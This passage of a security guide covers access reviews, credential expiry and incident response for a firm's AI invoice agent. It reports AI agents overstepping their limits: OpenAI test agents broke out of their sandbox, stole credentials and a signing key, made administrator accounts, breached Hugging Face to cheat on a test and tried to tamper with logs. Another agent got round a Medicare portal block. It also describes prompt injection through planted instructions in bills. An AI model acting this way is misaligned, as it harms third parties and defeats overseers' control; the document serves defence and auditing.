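Older systems are a more immediate obstacle. The distributor's accounting package accepts a key but cannot record a second identity. South suggests a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the older system. It checks the delegated token, logs both identities and makes the request with the ordinary key. The package's log still shows only the key, so an investigator has to match the two logs by time and payment number.

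The gateway is useful only if the agent can't bypass it, so the firm should issue a new key, give it only to the gateway and delete the old one. The nightly script would then need separate access. After that, if the package's log has an entry for the new key with no matching entry in the gateway's log, someone else has a copy of the key.

A gateway like this can't help with the supplier portal, where the agent works through a web page and the supplier sees the clerk's session. South describes a proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which the company that runs an agent signs the agent's web requests. The supplier could then recognise the company, but would still not know what the clerk had authorised.

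Even a perfect record of who approved payment 2291 would not show why it was approved. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from government guidance in which compromised agents approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. A delegated token would not reveal that the agents were compromised.

To go further, the investigator needs to know what the agent had read. One aim of Booth and colleagues' project is to track the sources of prompts and data. If the distributor kept the bill, she can search it for planted instructions, then replay the task in a test copy with and without any suspicious passage. She should do this many times, since the agent's response may vary. If the agent approves the payment in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and in none without it, the passage is the likely cause. She still can't be certain what happened at 14:32, because the runs show only how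 the agent tends to behave.

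## Running the access review

By this point the auditor can list most of the distributor's credentials, say what they allow, and often tell who uses them. The next step is an access review, a check of whether each account should keep its permissions, repeated on a schedule or after a change. Unlike the search that produced the inventory, the review ends in decisions that someone has to carry out.

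| Step | Who does it | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope | Auditor and finance director | Dated list of agents and systems covered, with reasons for any exclusion |
| Reconcile the inventory with live systems | Each system's administrator exports the accounts; the auditor compares them | The raw exports and a list of mismatches |
| Justify each permission | The credential's owner | A written reason for each permission, with name and date |
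| Compare permissions with use | Auditor | Log extract showing when each permission was last used |
| Decide: keep, narrow or remove | A manager who does not own the credential | The decision, the reason and a deadline |
| Carry it out | Administrator | The system's own record of the change |
| Verify | Auditor | A new export and a refused request |

An outsider judging the review a year later should be able to repeat it from the exported records. A signed statement that the review took place is a poor substitute for those records.

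### Working through the inventory

Firms often review one application at a time. The Missouri Office of Administration's guidance for state agencies allows that as well as reviews of a whole system. For an agent, the wider review is better. The distributor's invoice agent reads bills in the mailbox and enters payments in the accounting package. Someone who reviewed only one of these would not notice that the same program reads documents from strangers and can move money. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, makes a similar point about separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can abuse it alone. A violation can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider all of them together. The auditor therefore starts with everything in the invoice agent's reach table and then moves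 on to the rest of the 350 credentials in the inventory.

The reviewer asks each administrator for a new export and compares it with the inventory. A credential that appears only in the export is either new or one that the earlier search missed. An entry that appears only in the inventory may be obsolete, or it may belong to a system whose credentials nobody exported.

Next, each owner gives a reason for every permission, rather than one reason for the whole account. The finance director, who has agreed to own the accounting key, can truthfully write that the agent needs it to draft payments, but that doesn't explain why the key should be able to change suppliers' bank details. When the auditor asks about that permission, the director has no reason to offer, because the clerks are supposed to make those changes.

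The log complicates his answer because it shows that someone or something used the key to make a few changes to suppliers' records last year. This doesn't prove that the key is needed, but the auditor should find out who made the changes before anyone blocks them. Lack of use doesn't prove that an account is unnecessary, either. NIST distinguishes temporary accounts, which a system can disable automatically, from infrequently used ones, such as an emergency login for network outages, which should stay available.

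With agents, a test for inactivity can also miss the worst cases. The contractor's mailbox connection has had no owner since the spring, but the test doesn't flag it because the agent uses it all day. An auditor will find the problem immediately by asking who owns the connection.

For the invoice agent, the firm might remove the clerk's portal login from the agent's settings and ask the supplier for a separate account. It might also remove the customer-database password. It might keep the mailbox connection but set it up again under a current employee.

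The accounting key is harder to restrict because the package offers only full and read-only keys. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) suggests other ways to limit a system account, such as restricting which computers can use it and when. The distributor can give the key only to its gateway and set the gateway to block changes to bank details. The inventory should then record both the gateway's block and the key's full permissions, because anyone who copied the key from the gateway would have those permissions.

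### Checking that the access has gone

An administrator who reports that a credential has been revoked may have removed the wrong key, or only one of two copies of a password, so the auditor should get a new export and confirm that the credential is missing or disabled. Whoever held the credential should then use it to request one harmless record, and the system should refuse. As with Railway's API, the tester has to read the whole reply, not just its status code. Some tokens keep working for a while after revocation, so the test is worth repeating later.

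The system's log is useful for a few weeks afterwards. If a credential had a holder that nobody recorded, that holder's requests will now fail, and the logged failures may show where the holder is.

The auditor should also watch what the agent does next. If it can no longer open the supplier's portal but still has to match that supplier's bills, it may look for another login, as Anthropic's models sometimes did. The auditor should make sure the agent has a permitted way to finish the job, even if that only means asking the clerk.

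### What the standards require and what they advise

NIST wrote its catalogue for US federal agencies, so for a private firm it is advice unless a contract or regulator requires it. AC-2, the control on account management, calls for organisations to "review accounts for compliance with account management requirements". AC-6(7), which supplements the control on least privilege, adds a review of privileges "to validate the need for such privileges" and their removal where necessary. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* places AC-6(7) in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, the sets of controls for systems whose failure would do substantial harm. The list of changes NIST published with its August 2025 release includes neither AC-2 nor AC-6.

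PCI DSS applies to organisations that handle payment-card data, so the distributor has to follow it if the company takes card payments, but only for the systems involved. The provisions below were best practice until 31 March 2025 and have been mandatory since.

| Provision | What it covers | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | All accounts on a system | The organisation decides |
| NIST AC-6(7) | Privileges of the users or roles that the organisation names | The organisation decides |
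| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts, including suppliers' | At least every six months |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | As the firm's own risk analysis sets |
| PCI DSS 8.6.3 | Changing the passwords of application and system accounts | As the risk analysis sets, and whenever someone suspects a leak |

PCI DSS sets a fixed limit on the time between reviews for people's accounts, but not for an agent's service account. For an agent's account, a firm could, in principle, write a risk analysis that allows three years between reviews. Assessors have to examine that analysis, and an auditor should ask for it before asking whether the reviews took place on time. For both kinds of account, the firm must address inappropriate access, and the standard also requires that "management acknowledges that access remains appropriate".

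PCI DSS also has a guidance column, which people can easily mistake for rules. It gives the example of a manager who reviews a team's access monthly and a senior manager who does so quarterly. It also describes changing system passwords at least once a year as best practice, so a supplier who claims that PCI DSS requires yearly changes is treating advice as a requirement.

PCI DSS requirement 8.6.2 forbids firms to write passwords into scripts or settings files if the passwords belong to system accounts that a person could also log in to. The distributor's customer-database password might break that rule. Requirement 8.6.1 restricts people's use of accounts meant for software and requires that any action they take through one be attributable to an individual. The clerk's portal login is the opposite case, because software is using an account meant for a person. If the portal came under PCI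 DSS, the login would count as a user account, and it could easily pass the six-monthly review because the clerk still works at the firm and still needs it. A reviewer has to ask who else uses the login, though the rule for user accounts doesn't explicitly require it.

PCI DSS v4.0.1 was still current when the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on it between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to the Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The Council's announcement, *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*, describes the request as the start of work on the next version, so the standard's wording may change.

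OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance, has one list of leading risks for non-human identities and another for agents. Both lists are advice, so a claim that a product "complies with OWASP" has no clear meaning. Otsuka and colleagues note that the list for agents gives guidelines for reducing each of its ten risks but doesn't prescribe authorisation controls that a firm could implement directly. An auditor can use the list for agents to check whether her review has overlooked a kind of risk.

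### Reviews by the calendar and after a change

A scheduled review is easy to plan and document, but an account that loses its owner the day after one review won't be checked until the next. A review triggered by a change can happen sooner, but it depends on someone noticing the change and telling the reviewer. NIST's account-management control requires organizations both to review accounts periodically and to notify account managers when a user leaves or transfers, an account is no longer needed, or someone's need for access changes.

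These triggers suit accounts whose users change little between reviews, but an agent can change a great deal while its account stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change after a firm registers it, and that these changes alter its behaviour. An operator should therefore add some triggers.

A new model version should prompt an access review even though it changes no permissions, because the new model may be more inclined than the old one to exceed its task, as Opus 4.6 was. If the distributor's supplier moves the invoice agent to another model, the firm should reconsider whether that model should have a key that can change bank details.

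A new tool can immediately extend the agent's reach. If someone gives the invoice agent a web browser, the agent may gain access to every account logged in on that browser, so the auditor has to recalculate the reach table.

Changed instructions are the easiest trigger to miss. On 1 October, the finance director told the agent to pay matching bills under $500. The accounting key could already approve payments, so nobody had to grant a new permission, and software that monitors permission changes would not have raised an alert. But the agent began using a previously unused permission every day, without a clerk's approval. The director's instruction deserved a review at least as much as a new key would have.

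An owner's departure should trigger a review of any account, but the review is more urgent for an agent's account because the agent keeps working. The contractor's connection kept reading the mail after he left, whereas a departing clerk's own account at least falls idle. The personnel department should notify the reviewer whenever a credential's owner leaves or changes jobs. NIST also requires a process for changing the password of a shared account when someone leaves the group that uses it.

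The firm can detect some of these changes automatically. At each review, the auditor records the model's name, the list of tools and a fingerprint of the instructions, similar to the fingerprints that protect the log. Every night, a program compares these records with the live settings. It won't detect when a supplier replaces the model but keeps the same name, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of such replacements.

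If staff adjust the agent's wording twice a week, a full review each time would mean about a hundred reviews a year, and people would soon stop taking them seriously. The person making the change could instead answer whether the agent will use a permission it has not used before and whether it will read material from a new source. A yes to either question should trigger a review of the credentials concerned. For a spelling correction, the nightly program's record of the change is enough.

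The end of a trial is another good time to run the review. PCI DSS requires firms to remove test accounts before a system goes into production. A review on the day the invoice agent went live could have found the clerk's login while she still remembered entering it.

### What a sample can find

Checking every credential is slow, so a manager may propose checking a random tenth. Suppose that the inventory is complete, with all 400 of the distributor's credentials, and that 8 of them are orphaned. The auditor draws 40 at random. Each orphan has a 90% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that all eight are outside it is about

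0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The exact calculation, which accounts for her never drawing the same credential twice, gives a 42.7% chance that the sample contains no orphans. In that case, the manager might conclude that none exist.

A larger sample does not help much. She would have to check 124 credentials for a 95% chance of including at least one orphan, and 398 for the same chance of including all eight, so she might as well check every credential.

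Sampling also can't find anything missing from the inventory. The distributor's real inventory has 350 entries, and the earlier estimate put at least another 50 outside it. The auditor could check all 350 entries perfectly and still miss any orphans outside the inventory.

A sample is more useful for judging a review that someone else has completed. The auditor picks 40 of the 400 decisions and repeats the work, from the owner's reason to the refused request. If several turn out wrong, the firm should redo the whole review. If all 40 are right, the review was probably not terrible, but it could still contain errors. If 27 of the 400 decisions were wrong, a sample of 40 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

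### How long an orphaned account survives

Suppose the firm reviews all its credentials every 90 days, and each review has a 30% chance of missing a given orphan. An account can lose its owner on any day between reviews, so on average it waits 45 days for the next one. If that review misses it, it lasts another 90 days, and so on. The average number of reviews that miss it is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the average survival is

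45 + 90 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 84 days.

If reviews are *T* days apart and each has a chance *q* of missing an orphan, the orphan lasts *T*/2 + *T* × *q*/(1 − *q*) days on average, provided the firm removes it on the day it finds it. If removal takes a month, the average rises to 114 days.

| Change to the review | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days, 30% missed | 84 days |
| Every 180 days, 30% missed | 167 days |
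| Every 90 days, 15% missed | 61 days |
| Every 45 days, 30% missed | 42 days |

The reviewer may become less careful if she has to do twice as many reviews, so the table may overstate the benefit of frequent reviews. If moving to a 45-day schedule raised the share she missed from 30% to about 58%, the firm would do twice the work for no improvement.

Triggers can shorten the delay more. If notices from the personnel department let the firm remove 80% of orphans within two days, and the quarterly review removes the rest after an average of 84 days, the overall average falls to about 18 days (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 84).

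Some orphans last much longer than the average. Under the original assumptions, 2.7% get through three reviews and last at least 270 days. The real figure could be much worse, because the formula is only correct if each review is an independent chance to find the account. Reviewers are more likely to miss the same accounts repeatedly, for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where 30% of orphans are of a kind the reviewer never recognises, those accounts survive however many reviews she runs. Changing the reviewer or the method would then help more than changing the schedule.

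### How reviewers fail

A reviewer can approve a list without reading it. If the distributor sends one manager all 350 entries, he can finish in under an hour by spending ten seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would take 29 hours, which nobody has planned for, and his signature would look the same either way. The review software may record the time of each decision, and a run of approvals a few seconds apart is a good reason to repeat the review. Better still, the distributor can divide the entries among several managers, list the agent's credentials first, and leave each decision blank instead of preselecting "keep".

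Owners are poor judges of their own access. The finance director asked for the invoice agent and doesn't want it to stop. Had the contractor stayed, he would have been the obvious person to vouch for the mailbox connection, but also the one with the most to lose if it turned out to be too broad. Owners should explain why the access is needed, since they know the work, but someone else should decide whether to keep it. The Missouri Office of Administration accepts reviews by an agency's own systems staff, internal auditors or external auditors. Systems staff are the weakest choice for any account they run themselves, though they may be the only people who understand it.

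A firm can also make the right decision and never carry it out. The manager marks a key for removal, the request joins a queue, the administrator worries that the nightly reports will stop, and the key still works at the next review. An auditor who reads only the decisions will miss this, so she should look in the new export for every entry marked "remove" in the previous review. This takes minutes and is probably the best single test of whether a firm's reviews have any effect.

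The calculation above assumes a 30% miss rate, but a firm can measure its own. Someone other than the reviewer adds 20 false entries to the list, each describing a harmless dummy credential with no owner or an excessive permission. If the reviewer approves six of them, the measured miss rate is 30%. With only 20 entries, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, and the average survival from 57 days to about 150. Repeating the test at each review narrows the range. The false entries also have to resemble the real problems, because a reviewer who spots every account labelled "former employee" may still approve a current clerk's login that an agent has been using.

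### An AI system as reviewer

Every night, a language model could read all 350 entries with their logs and compare each permission with its stated purpose. NIST already encourages organisations to use automated tools to support account management, for example to report unusual activity. Anthropic has used an older model to check some of a newer model's actions.

But the reviewing model reads text others wrote. Owners fill in the purpose field, outside companies choose the names of their applications, and an agent may have written some of its own notes. An attacker could name an application "Payroll backup, approved by audit, do not remove" and hope the model believes it. A human reviewer might believe it too, but could call the payroll department to check. If the reviewer and the invoice agent use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes, such as treating an old instruction as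 permission for something new.

The reviewing system could itself end up with an opaque account if the firm gives it administrator access to every service. It doesn't need any access to live systems, because the auditor can give it the exports and logs as files with the credentials removed.

The firm can use the same test to measure how well the model reviews, by giving the false entries to both the model and the manager and comparing what each misses. If each misses 30% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%, and the average time a bad entry survives falls from 84 days to 54. The manager should record his own decisions before seeing the model's, because the benefit shrinks if he agrees with the model out of habit.

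PCI DSS requires management to acknowledge that access is appropriate, so a firm under that standard can't leave the final approval to the model. At other firms, the model should be free to add entries to the list that people examine, but never to remove one. If it wrongly questions a permission, somebody spends five minutes defending it, whereas wrongly clearing one may leave an orphan in place until the next review or much longer.

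## Making access expire and cutting it off

An orphaned account at the distributor lasts 84 days on average, by the last section's figures, because it keeps working until somebody notices it. A credential with an expiry date stops working whether or not anyone remembers it. But expiry may come too late to stop an agent that is misusing its access, or may interrupt one halfway through legitimate work. The distributor therefore has to decide how long each credential should last, and it needs a way to cut one off early.

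### Four ways to give the agent the same access

Suppose the distributor could choose again how its invoice agent gets into the accounting package, and the package supported every option.

| Design | What the firm gains | What breaks | New point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Simplicity; almost every product accepts one | Nothing, until someone has to replace it in a hurry | Everyone and everything with a copy |
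| Regularly changed key | A stolen copy stops working at the next change | Any program that did not get the new key | Whoever distributes the new keys |
| Short-lived token for each task | A stolen token soon expires and permits little | Tasks that outlast the token; products that accept only keys | The server that issues tokens, and whoever runs it |
| Intermediary that makes the call | The agent has no secret to leak, and the firm can cut access in one place | Websites and services that the intermediary does not support | The intermediary and its administrator |

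Long-lived keys can be misused long after people have forgotten them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in a public dataset. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an agent confirmed the accounts could write to the platform and then passed the credentials to other agents. If those credentials had lasted only an hour, they would almost certainly have expired before the agents found them.

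Changing a key every 90 days limits this. A thief who copies the key on a random day can use it for 45 days on average, and weekly changes would reduce that to three and a half. But if the thief can read the settings file where the firm puts each new key, he can copy the new one too. Changing a key can also break programs that use it. The distributor's nightly script has a copy of the accounting key, so if someone changes the key on Monday and forgets to update the script, there will be no reports on Tuesday.

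The agent can request a new short-lived token for each bill, perhaps valid for ten minutes and only for that supplier. It still has to prove its identity to get each token. If it does this with a password in a settings file, the firm still has a long-lived secret, now stored somewhere else. It is better for the computer system that runs the agent to confirm the agent's identity with a certificate that the system renews automatically.

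The server that issues the tokens signs them with a secret key. Anyone who steals this signing key can make tokens for any account, with any permissions and any expiry date. OpenAI's agents stole one on 13 July and used it to make themselves an administrator's token.

A policy of short lifetimes may also have exceptions that nobody knows about. On 9 July, the same agents obtained one-year tokens from an OpenAI service without logging in, although their later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. An auditor should therefore read the expiry date in a live token and check whether the service has other ways of issuing tokens.

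The gateway that the distributor already needs for its logs could be the intermediary, since it alone would hold the accounting key. A hostile bill couldn't trick the agent into revealing a key it never had, but it could still trick the agent into requesting a payment, so the gateway should also examine each request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent can get, from action control, which also governs what the agent does with its tools at the moment it acts. A gateway can do both. It could, for example, limit the agent to fifty payments an hour.

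However, anyone who takes over the gateway gets every key in it. OpenAI's systems concentrated access in two similar places, and agents got into both. One was Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the agents so that they didn't need to contact the public internet, but it became their main route there. The other was the service where OpenAI stored secrets in the cloud. Agents read 956 secrets from it on 19 July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

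A gateway is probably the best choice for the distributor's accounting package, which accepts only keys. Short-lived tokens are probably best for the mailbox, which already supports them. The gateway's key should still change regularly, which is easy once only the gateway holds it.

### Why firms rarely change machine credentials

Only 8% of organisations change more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, according to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). SANS Institute figures also show that 59% change fewer than half each quarter. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 15% don't know how often they change them.

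The survey's best-known figure is less reliable. SANS writes that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate the majority" of these credentials on a 90-day cycle. But if the three answers above don't overlap, they account for 82% of organisations, and the other 18% change between half and three-quarters of their credentials, which is a majority. The 92% seems to be everyone outside the top 8%, including those who don't know, and it doesn't mean that 92% never change a credential.

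These figures, like the others in the survey, are self-reported, and SANS Institute thanks sponsors of the event where it presented the results. The general finding is still believable, because people have an obvious reason to leave keys alone. ITPro reports that SANS found they often fear a change will break a service account and cause downtime.

That fear is reasonable. If the distributor changed all 400 of its credentials every quarter, it would make 1,600 changes a year, or more than six every working day. If one change in a hundred went wrong, the firm would have 16 failures a year. An administrator could be blamed for each one, while the theft that the changes guard against might never happen.

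Most of the danger comes from unrecorded key holders. The distributor can reduce it by creating a second accounting key while the old one still works and giving the new one to every known holder. The administrator then watches the log until nothing has used the old key for at least a month, so that any month-end job has had time to run. He disables the old key before deleting it, because disabling it may be reversible. If the package allows only one key at a time, he has to make the change at a quiet hour, with the people responsible for each program ready to test it.

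During the overlap, a thief's copy of the old key keeps working too. That risk is acceptable for a routine change, but if someone may have stolen the key, the firm should disable it immediately and accept the missing reports.

### Why a disabled account may keep working

Suppose the invoice agent receives a 60-minute token at 14:00, and an administrator disables the agent's account a second later. At 14:30 the agent is still approving payments, because the accounting service checks only that the token has a valid signature and hasn't expired. It doesn't check with the issuing server that the account is still active. Disabling the account stops the server from issuing new tokens but doesn't affect the one the agent already has.

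At one call a second, the agent could make up to 3,600 further calls. A token with *L* seconds left allows up to *L* × *r* calls at *r* calls per second. If the administrator acts at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half the maximum, or 1,800. Twenty copies of the agent, each with its own new token, could make up to 72,000.

The firm can shorten the token's life or make the service check more often. The figures below again assume one call a second.

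| How the service decides | Further calls after the firm disables the account |
|---|---|
| Accepts a 60-minute token until it expires | Up to 3,600 |
| Accepts a 5-minute token until it expires | Up to 300 |
| Fetches a list of cancelled tokens every 30 seconds | Up to 30 |
| Asks the issuing server about every call | None, except a call already in progress |

Checking every call with the issuing server makes the accounting service depend on that server. The agent's 3,600 calls an hour require 3,600 checks, each of which adds a delay. If the server is unavailable, the service must either refuse every call, which stops the firm's payments, or accept tokens it can't check, which gives an attacker a reason to knock the server out. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

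The distributor could let the agent read purchase orders until its token expires, since a few hundred extra reads would do little harm, but check with the server before every payment or change of bank details. Even a five-minute token lasts too long for the most destructive actions, since the agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds to carry one out.

An administrator also has to cancel anything else that can give access. The agent's refresh token may keep working if the server doesn't check whether the account is disabled. Someone may have used the account to create API keys or approve connections to other services, and some products leave these working. For example, when the distributor disables the contractor's old administrator account, his mailbox connection may keep working, or it may stop, which would also stop the invoice agent's work.

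In an emergency, the firm can replace the server's signing key, which invalidates every token signed with the old key once all the services have stopped accepting that key. This logs out everyone else too, but if someone has stolen the signing key, the firm has to replace it, because the thief can make new tokens faster than the firm can cancel them.

The auditor can run a drill to measure how long all this takes at the distributor, so that the firm learns of a long delay, such as 47 minutes, before it has to cut off an attacker. On a quiet morning, the agent requests a harmless record every second while the administrator disables its account and notes when the first refusal arrives.

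### What credentials did in the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments, with some safeguards off so that it could measure their full abilities. In a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to cheat on the test. The agents had inferred that the platform might hold the test's solutions.

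OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. Many of its research programs shared one credential for Artifactory. On 26 June, agents used that credential and a flaw in the software to become administrators and created two administrator accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

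After Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders looked again and found an account that nobody had authorised. On 5 July they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it without the shared credential and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Revoking the credentials was right, but it couldn't close a route that depended on a different flaw that nobody yet knew about. It also didn't change the models. OpenAI had trained some of the returning agents during the weeks when Artifactory offered a way onto the internet and a place to leave messages for other agents. The people in charge of the response didn't yet understand how much the agents were using those messages, which included credentials.

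Between 11 and 13 July, the agents combined exposed user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, collected more credentials inside those systems, and used them to go further. They gained access to cloud services, private code, the company's internal network and its messaging platform. Hugging Face reported on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to change their access tokens.

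OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents running a different model found the stolen Artifactory signing key among files that earlier agents left behind. They used it to make themselves a new administrator's token, so they didn't need an account from the earlier attack.

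An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC that day. Agents were reading secrets from the cloud store by 14:43 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The new account lasted until 00:55 the next morning. Altogether, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made.

The connection with Hugging Face was discovered on 20 July because OpenAI had kept the agents' files. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives an earlier version, from an OpenAI conference talk, in which Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. The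 later report is more precise in specifying two, and it leaves open whether the others still worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts this, conceding that some could have triggered an earlier response. When its new monitoring of models' reasoning raises a warning, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false. If responders had applied such a rule to the 19 July alert, they would have stopped the runs two hours before the agents began reading the 956 secrets. OpenAI also claims the new monitoring would have caught the original activity more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

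### The order of work when an unknown account turns up

SANS reports that 68% of organisations detect attacks on accounts and credentials within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. A firm that has agreed in advance on the order of steps should be able to contain attacks somewhat sooner.

Suppose the distributor's auditor finds a user called "invoices-backup" in the accounting package. It has full permissions, nobody remembers creating it, and the log shows that someone or something made it at three in the morning with the accounting key. Once a person with the authority to do so has paused the invoice agent, the firm should work in this order:

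1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, the list of users and the agent's files to a place the agent can't reach.
2. Stop new credentials. Block the creation of users and keys in the accounting package, and stop the login system from issuing tokens to the agent.
3. Revoke existing credentials. Disable the unknown user, the accounting key, and the agent's tokens and sessions.
4. Replace every secret within reach, using the reach table with its eight places.
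5. Look for accounts the system created, both in those eight places and on outside websites.
6. Tell those affected, including the courier company, the suppliers and possibly the bank.

If the administrator deletes the unknown user before anyone copies the records, he may delete its history too, and the firm won't know what the account did. OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack if responders had deleted the agents' files. An agent may also try to alter the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an outside investigation of the incident arranged by the research organisation METR. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the test's scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it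 observed affected the logs available to its scorers and monitors.

Copying records has to take minutes, because the holder of a live token can make another 3,600 calls during an hour of copying. If money is already leaving, the administrator should suspend the account before copying anything. Suspension usually keeps the history that deletion would destroy. If the firm's logs already go to a separate store, the administrator has little left to copy in an emergency.

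An administrator who revokes credentials before blocking the creation of new ones may have to start again. If "invoices-backup" can create users, whoever controls it can create another user while the administrator is disabling the accounting key. The agents with the stolen signing key could likewise sign new tokens while someone cancelled their existing ones one at a time.

If secrets are replaced too early, the intruder can get the new ones too. The invoice agent can read the settings file that holds the customer-database password, so a new password in that file is no safer than the old one. The courier company sends its password-reset links to the invoice mailbox, which the agent also reads. The firm has to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox and the files before it changes either password.

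The firm should replace every secret within reach, including those that the log doesn't show anyone taking, because reading a password in an old email may look the same in the log as ordinary work. A list of the secrets that someone definitely touched still helps the firm decide which to replace first. Hugging Face used language models to make such a list from more than 17,000 recorded events. It finished in hours and says the job would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

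A search for accounts that the system created works best after the firm has cut off access, because otherwise the system can create more in places the auditor has already checked. The search should also cover stray copies of secrets. The signing key that let agents back in on 19 July was in leftover files, so a list of users would not have shown it.

The full notice comes last because it depends on what the earlier steps find, and a hasty one can mislead, as Salesloft's first notices about Drift did. But a short warning should go out as soon as the firm knows whose credentials are involved. Only the courier company can check its own logs for the stolen login, and it may know something the distributor doesn't. OpenAI learned of its role by contacting Hugging Face before it had finished investigating. The warning shouldn't go through the invoice mailbox, in case whoever controls the unknown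 account is reading it.

Before restarting the agent, the distributor should also be able to explain who or what created "invoices-backup" and why. If the agent created it because it had no other way to finish a blocked task, it will probably try something similar with its new credentials. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found the unauthorised account, with the known flaw blocked, and the agents got out within about a day.

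### How long three disclosures took

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems. The delays in three of these cases are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

| Incident | Delay | What the delay covers | Part played by credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | First entry to production systems on 11 July, until OpenAI identified its agents' likely role on 20 July | Central |
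| Australian Medicare portal | 83 days | Entry on 19 June, Australian time, until OpenAI's email on 10 September | None found |
| Anthropic's tests | 91 to 120 days | The earliest breach, in April, until the public announcement on 30 July | An account the model opened itself, in the PyPI case |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and Dubach writes on a personal blog that it cut off access on 13 July. The nine days are how long OpenAI took to find out whose agents were involved, not how long Hugging Face took to notice the attack. Counting from the 27 June alert, when responders first saw agents misusing Artifactory, OpenAI took 23 days.

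Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and the portal supplied statistics about it to researchers. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the portal blocked it from some information, and that it found a way around the block. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, puts the access at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, roughly 83 days later. The first article uses the American date for the access, 18 June, and counting from that date gives 84 days.

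According to the email, the model had not needed a private account or password, and OpenAI had found no evidence that it accessed credentials or patients' records. Even a complete inventory of the agent's credentials would therefore have missed this access. An operator could have found it only by examining the agent's internet activity. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had not detected the breach.

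OpenAI knew about the access for at least 29 of the 83 days without telling anyone in the Australian government. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company explained the gap by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. That makes the delay harder to defend, since the victim couldn't investigate an attack it didn't know about.

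Reconstructing events afterwards is also expensive. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, with its own models doing much of the reading. A firm like the distributor has far less data, but it will have nothing to review if it deletes its agent's logs after a month.

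Anthropic's figure is the hardest to interpret. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July and the earliest of the badly configured tests to April. That interval doesn't show when Anthropic learned of the breaches or told the organisations concerned, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that Anthropic was slower than OpenAI. In the PyPI case, the model used an account it had opened itself, so no victim had a stolen credential to revoke, and PyPI had no obvious reason to connect the new account with Anthropic.

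Further delays followed in Australia after OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for reports of security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of it for nine days. The distributor can guard against both kinds of delay by adding a named security contact to each supplier's entry in its inventory and having somebody read its own security mailbox every day, including weekends.

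## Who should hold administrative control

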